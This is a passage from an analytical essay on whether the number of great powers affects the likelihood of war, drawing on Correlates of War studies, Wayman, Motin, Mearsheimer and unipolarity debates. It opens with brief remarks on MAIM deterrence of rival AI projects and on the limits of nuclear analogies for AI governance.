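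Hendrycks and Khoja's best reply is that the alternatives may be worse. If neither country can threaten the other's project, the one that is behind can only race, negotiate or accept the result. This is a reason to want MAIM to work, but it is little evidence that it will. A government that relied on MAIM might have to choose between a risky attack and a defeat it had expected to prevent.

### Where the comparison with nuclear weapons breaks down

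Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. These works often note that AI is useful across the whole economy, that private companies build most of it, and that software is much harder to monitor than nuclear material. A country can have modern hospitals and factories without nuclear weapons, but it might lose a good deal of economic growth if it gave up advanced AI, so it would demand more in return than it would for giving up nuclear weapons.

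Controls on AI chips resemble controls on enriched uranium, since chips and uranium are both physical goods that few countries can produce. But chips give off no radiation for inspectors to detect, and anyone can copy a model once its weights are public, whereas a country with a published bomb design still needs uranium or plutonium to build the weapon.

The largest difference may be in what governments believe. After Hiroshima, nobody doubted what an atomic bomb could do to a city, but governments still disagree about whether superintelligence is possible soon and how dangerous it would be. Hatz reports an argument by Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues that the superpowers could agree on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty only once both knew that each could destroy the other. Washington and Beijing have no such shared understanding of AI, so a threat that seems obvious to one could surprise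 the other.

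## What the record of wars shows

Political scientists have tried to settle whether two great powers are safer than many by counting wars. Most of them use data from the Correlates of War project, which J. David Singer started at the University of Michigan in the 1960s. It lists wars and major powers since 1816 and estimates each country's share of the world's population, industry and armed force. Researchers still have to decide which years were bipolar and which wars matter, and their choices have led them to very different conclusions.

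### Two dominant powers and two tight blocs

Wayman's study is the most useful for judging Waltz's argument because it separates the concentration of power from bloc formation. He measured both at roughly five-year intervals between 1816 and 1965, and counted the fighting in the five years after each measurement in nation-months, so a year-long war between two countries counts as 24.

Wayman called the system bipolar in power when the two strongest states held more than half of the major powers' combined capabilities. By that rule, it was multipolar 34 per cent of the time. The multipolar years saw 27 per cent of the wars involving a major power, slightly fewer than chance would predict. But three-quarters of the wars in those years were large, including both world wars, while three-quarters of the wars in bipolar years were small.

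| | Multipolar years | Bipolar years |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the whole period | 34% | 66% |
| Share of all the wars | 27% | 73% |
| Large wars, as a share of all the wars | 20% | 18% |
| Small wars, as a share of all the wars | 7% | 55% |

The last two rows follow from Wayman's figures. In any given year, a large war was about twice as likely to break out when power was spread more widely, and a small war was about four times as likely when two states dominated. This is close to what Waltz expected, since he thought two great powers would overreact and fight limited wars but avoid large ones.

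The main problem is that Waltz counted five or more great powers in about eighty of the roughly one hundred years Wayman classes as bipolar. Only the other twenty came after 1945. The threshold is also low, because the top two of any four states always hold at least half of the total. And it cannot distinguish two equal powers from one dominant power. For example, the top two of five powers hold 60 per cent if the shares are 30, 30, 20, 10 and 10 per cent, and also if they are 45, 15, 15, 15 and 10. Wayman's result therefore supports a broader claim than Waltz's, that concentrated power limits the size of wars.

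To measure bloc formation, Wayman treated any group of major powers as one bloc if each had a defence pact with all the others. He then divided the total number of blocs and unattached powers by the number of major powers. In 1955, for example, the United States, Britain and France formed one bloc and the Soviet Union and China another, so there were two blocs among five powers and the score was 0.4. A low score means tight blocs. The scores were lowest just before the First World War and during the Cold War.

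The correlation between this measure and the concentration of power was 0.01, which is almost no relationship. Knowing that two states dominated a period therefore barely helps predict whether the major powers had formed two camps, and a study that uses one word for both will mix them up.

In the twentieth century, looser blocs went with less war. The correlation between changes in bloc looseness and changes in war was −0.56, so changes in the blocs can account for about 31 per cent of the variation in changes in war. In the nineteenth century, by contrast, blocs tended to loosen before wars. Wayman suggests that governments in that century left their alliances when they sensed danger, to keep their options open, but he had no measure of hostility to test this.

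The twentieth-century result is also uncertain, because it rests on only about a dozen measurements and because governments that expect a war may tighten their alliances to prepare for it. Wayman acknowledged that cause and effect could run in both directions. If his interpretation is right, the safest arrangement is two dominant powers without two tight blocs. Waltz would then be right about the number of powers, and his critics Deutsch and Singer would be right about the danger of tight blocs.

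### Why other studies disagree

Some studies disagree because they measure different features of war. Haas (1970), in *International Subsystems*, compared regional groups of states in Europe, Asia and Hawaii and concluded that "bipolarity brings fewer but longer wars". Wayman, however, found that wars were more frequent but smaller when two states dominated. Nilsson (2021), in *The Magnitude of Warfare Revisited*, applied five measures of polarity to the years 1816 to 1992 and found that wars lasted longer, on average, when there were more poles.

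Haas's evidence is the weakest of the three. He compared a small number of systems, using 33 measures of how each was organised and dozens more of its wars. With so many measures and so few cases, some patterns will appear by chance. Wayman also suspected that Haas had classified systems as bipolar or multipolar by impression, without saying whether he was judging power or alliances.

The result also depends on the period studied. In 1972 Singer, Stuart Bremer and John Stuckey compared the concentration of power with the amount of war between 1820 and 1965. In the nineteenth century there was less war when the major powers were more equal, but in the twentieth there was less when power was more concentrated, a change that is hidden when the two centuries are analysed together.

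Edward Mansfield's work suggests one explanation for such a reversal. He argued in 1993 that the number of great powers does not show how unequal they are, so researchers should also study how concentrated power is. In related work, he found that wars involving major powers were most common when concentration was moderate and rarer when it was very low or very high. If that is correct, a rise in concentration could make war more likely in one century and less likely in another, depending on the starting level.

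The largest disagreements come from how researchers count blocs. In 1975 Bueno de Mesquita found that war increased with the number of possible pairs of blocs, with a correlation of 0.32. This seems to contradict Wayman, but Bueno de Mesquita counted blocs among all countries, while Wayman looked only at major powers. Bueno de Mesquita's data for 1960 included a bloc of Finland and Mongolia. Adding it to the ten others raised the number of possible pairs from 45 to 55, as much as adding NATO would have. His measure places the 1950s among the four decades with the most blocs, although they were the most bipolar decade since Napoleon by Wayman's. Wayman's measure is more relevant to great-power war, since it is hard to see how a bloc of Finland and Mongolia could have affected the risk of such a war.

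Bueno de Mesquita (1978), in *Systemic Polarization and the Occurrence and Duration of War*, separated the number of poles from how tightly their members were bound together. He found no support for the usual claims about the number of poles, but he found that twentieth-century wars were closely linked to blocs becoming tighter. Wayman found the same link using different methods, which makes it one of the better-supported findings in this literature, at least for the twentieth century.

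Scholars disagree even about how to classify past periods by polarity. The Stimson Center's *Assumption Testing* (2023) notes that three analyses classified the world of 1919 in three different ways, one of them as unipolar. It also quotes the political scientist Joseph Grieco, who sees very little reason, in evidence or logic, to think that polarity affects the chance of war at all. His scepticism is understandable, but inconsistent results from inconsistent measures don't show that polarity has no effect. *A comparative test of theories of polarity and conflict* (2009), a University of Alabama thesis, attributes the contradictory results to the lack of a common definition.

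### How surprising the long peace was

Waltz acknowledged that he had only two systems to observe, the multipolar one before 1945 and the bipolar one after. In *Back to the Future* (1990), Mearsheimer shared Waltz's view of bipolarity but admitted that no empirical study had settled the question, and said that his own case rested mainly on deduction.

There is only one modern bipolar period to study, and it may have stayed peaceful by luck. To estimate how likely that is, suppose that wars start at random, at a steady average rate. If one starts every *m* years on average, the chance of going *t* years without one is *e* to the power −*t*/*m*, where *e* is about 2.718. For 45 years, that chance depends heavily on which wars are counted.

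*The Long Peace* (Siverson and Ward, 2002) lists ten wars since 1816 with major powers on both sides. Nine began before the end of 1945, an average of one every 14.4 years. *War and Peace* (Levy, 2002) puts the average over the past five centuries at one great-power war per decade, though these wars became less frequent over time. *Two's Company, Three's a Crowd* (Motin, 2024) cites an earlier list by Levy of ten much larger wars between 1556 and 1945. In Popular Science's *Is War Really In Decline?*, the political scientist Bear Braumoeller puts wars on the scale of the two world wars at one or two per century.

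| Wars that count | Average interval | Chance of none in 45 years |
|---|---|---|
| All great-power wars, past five centuries | 10 years | 1% |
| Wars with major powers on both sides, 1816–1945 | 14.4 years | 4% |
| Levy's ten largest wars, 1556–1945 | 39 years | 32% |
| Wars like the two world wars | 50 to 100 years | 41–64% |

A complete absence of war between great powers during the Cold War would probably reflect more than luck, but the absence of a third world war could easily have been luck. It is doubtful that no great powers fought each other, because China fought the United States in Korea and the Correlates of War project counts China as a major power from 1950. Waltz did not count China as a pole, so the peace was unbroken by his standard. But applying his strict standard after 1945 and a looser one before it exaggerates the contrast between the two periods.

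Siverson and Ward argue that a long peace between two particular powers is fairly common. They counted 881 unbroken 42-year stretches of peace between pairs of major powers in 2,660 pair-years of peace, and from this estimated a probability of about one-third. Because the stretches overlap, this method counts a long peace many times. The United States and Britain, at peace for 103 years in their data, contribute 62 of the 881 stretches.

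A simpler calculation from their data avoids the overlap. From 1816 to 1913 the major powers had 1,476 pair-years in which a war could have started, and pairs went to war seven times, or once in 211 pair-years. At that rate, a single pair has an 81 per cent chance of staying at peace for 45 years. Five powers form ten pairs, and the chance that all ten stay at peace for that long is 12 per cent.

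The contrast supports Mearsheimer's explicit argument that bipolarity is safer because there are fewer pairs of great powers that could go to war. But it also makes the Cold War peace weak evidence for the rest of Waltz's reasoning, about self-reliance and knowing one's enemy, because a single pair would probably have stayed at peace without those advantages. The 81 per cent figure is too high because it leaves out the world wars and because two bitter rivals are more likely to fight than an average pair, though nobody knows how much lower it should be.

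### Earlier systems

Earlier periods provide more cases. Hopf (1991), in *Polarity, the Offense-Defense Balance, and War*, studied Europe from 1495 to 1559, which he thought had changed from multipolar to bipolar partway through. *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648* (2013) gives 1521 as his dividing line. If Waltz was right, the bipolar period should have been more stable, but Hopf found about the same level of instability in both. He attributed this to the balance between attack and defence, which had hardly changed. In his account, that balance includes military technology, how easily a conqueror can use what it has taken, and what leaders believe about strategy.

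Hopf's comparison is useful because it covers one region over a short period, without nuclear weapons. But France, the Habsburgs and the Ottoman Empire were all strong after 1521, so it is debatable whether those years were bipolar. The same doubt applies to Copeland's use of the same rivalry. In *Polarity and International Stability*, an exchange with Hopf, Manus Midlarsky accepted that Europe had become only marginally more stable but thought polarity could still matter under some conditions.

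Motin looked much further back for systems with exactly three great powers. He counted "central wars", which he defines as high-intensity wars that involve most of the great powers and could destroy at least one of them.

| The three powers | Dates | Central wars | Years per war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt, the Seleucid Empire and Macedon | 281–202 BC | 4 | 20 |
| The Chinese kingdoms of Wei, Wu and Shu | AD 214–264 | 3 | 17 |
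| Eastern Wei, Western Wei and Liang, with their successors | AD 535–577 | 2 | 22 |

Overall, these systems had a central war every 19 years. The two weaker powers usually opposed the strongest, and when one power began to collapse, the other two rushed to take its territory. When Egypt was in a civil war in 203 BC, for example, Macedon and the Seleucid Empire secretly agreed to divide its possessions. The second-strongest power started seven of the nine wars, and the weakest started none. Motin argues that this is because the second power can hope to overtake the first, while the weakest fears being left alone with the winner.

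Motin counts nine central wars in the 174 years of his three tripolar systems. This fits Waltz's view that three is the worst number of great powers, but the evidence is thin. In earlier work on six bipolar systems, covering 1,015 years, Motin found a central war every 35 years on average. At that rate, about five would be expected in 174 years, and nine or more would occur by chance about 7 per cent of the time. Motin also says the fighting between Wei, Wu and Shu could be counted as a single long conflict. That would reduce the total to seven, and seven or more would occur by chance about 23 per cent of the time.

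Besides having the same number of powers, the three cases all involved fragments of a lost empire, and the rulers of all nine states wanted to restore the empire theirs had belonged to. Alexander the Great's successors wanted to rule everything he had conquered, and the Chinese kingdoms fought to reunify China. Rulers with such ambitions might have fought just as often if there had been two or five of them.

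Motin's figures are harder to reconcile with Waltz's main claim, that two powers are safer than many. Using Levy's list, Motin found a central war every 39 years in multipolar systems, slightly less often than in bipolar ones. In a footnote, he reports that a larger dataset gives one every 31 years with two great powers and one every 85 years with more than three. The results depend heavily on how he classified systems about which little information survives. Still, nothing in this older record suggests that bipolar systems have usually been more peaceful.

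### Mearsheimer's forecast for Europe

In a 1990 article, Mearsheimer made a prediction that could be tested, which is unusual in this debate. He expected that if the Cold War ended completely, Europe would again have several great powers and would become much more prone to crises and war. It would probably be more violent than it had been since 1945, though less violent than in the first 45 years of the century. To reduce the danger, he recommended that Germany acquire nuclear weapons.

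Mearsheimer made his forecast conditional on Soviet troops leaving Eastern Europe, American and British troops leaving Germany, and NATO ceasing to function as an alliance. Only the first happened. NATO took in most of the Soviet Union's former allies, and tens of thousands of American soldiers stayed in Europe. Mearsheimer had wrongly thought that a united Germany would not accept NATO for long.

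Mearsheimer's prediction has turned out to be correct about the amount of violence. By his own estimate, wars between European states killed no more than about 15,000 people between 1945 and 1990. The wars in the former Yugoslavia in the 1990s killed well over 100,000, and the war that followed Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine has killed hundreds of thousands of soldiers. The Stimson Center calls his prediction highly inaccurate and says that the war in Ukraine is hardly the general conflict he described. It is right that Germany, France and Britain have not come close to fighting one another.

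It is harder to say whether these wars support his reasoning. They broke out in countries that had lost the protection or control of a larger power and had not joined NATO, which suggests that the end of the old order did make Europe more dangerous. But the Yugoslav wars began with the break-up of a single country, and Russia attacked a much weaker neighbour. Neither resulted from the shifting alliances among equals that he and Waltz thought made multipolar systems dangerous. His forecast for western Europe cannot be tested while the United States keeps its troops there.

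### War under a single superpower

Most scholars who study the period after 1991 treat it as a world with one superpower and compare it with the bipolar Cold War. William Wohlforth argued in 1999 that such a world should be unusually peaceful. He reasoned that no state was strong enough to challenge the United States for first place, and that other powers had less reason to compete with each other because the United States could intervene.

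Nuno Monteiro replied that this left out wars between the superpower and much weaker states. With no equal to restrain it, the United States could use force more freely. Governments that opposed it had no great power to protect them, so they had reason to arm themselves and resist. He pointed out in 2011 that the United States had been at war in 13 of the 22 years since the Cold War ended.

Later evidence supports Monteiro's claim about American behaviour. *Unipolarity and the increasing frequency of US military intervention* (Hägerdal, Kushi and Toft, 2025) compared the years 1945 to 1990 with the years after, using a list of every American threat, display or use of force abroad up to 2019. Interventions became significantly more frequent after 1990, even in a statistical model that allowed for other likely causes and for the tendency of one intervention to lead to another.

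According to totals from the same project in Responsible Statecraft (2022), the United States intervened 392 times after 1776, with half of those interventions between 1950 and 2019 and more than a quarter after the Cold War. That is at most about 2.4 a year from 1950 to 1990 and at least 3.4 a year from 1991 to 2019. Some of the increase may have come from the terrorist attacks of 2001 rather than the absence of a rival. The count includes threats and shows of force as well as invasions, so it measures how often the United States acted, not how many people died.

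Hägerdal and colleagues caution that more American interventions need not mean a more violent world. In *War is on the Rocks*, Mueller (2021) counted only four wars between states in the previous thirty years, two of which the United States started by invading Afghanistan and Iraq. Civil wars became more common over roughly the same period. This record partly supports both Wohlforth and Monteiro, since the great powers did not fight each other but the strongest of them fought often.

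By 2026 the great powers had gone 81 years without a war among themselves, or 73 if Korea counts. From 1816 to 1945 they had fought one every 14.4 years on average. If that rate had continued, the chance of a peace of either length would have been less than 1 per cent. This is good evidence that something has made war between great powers rarer. But more than a third of those years came after the Soviet Union collapsed, so nuclear weapons fit the timing better than bipolarity does.

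The evidence about very large wars is much weaker. Braumoeller said we could be confident that they had become less frequent only if none occurred for another 70 to 75 years, or about 150 years in all. If two such wars happened per century on average, a gap that long would still occur by chance about one time in twenty.
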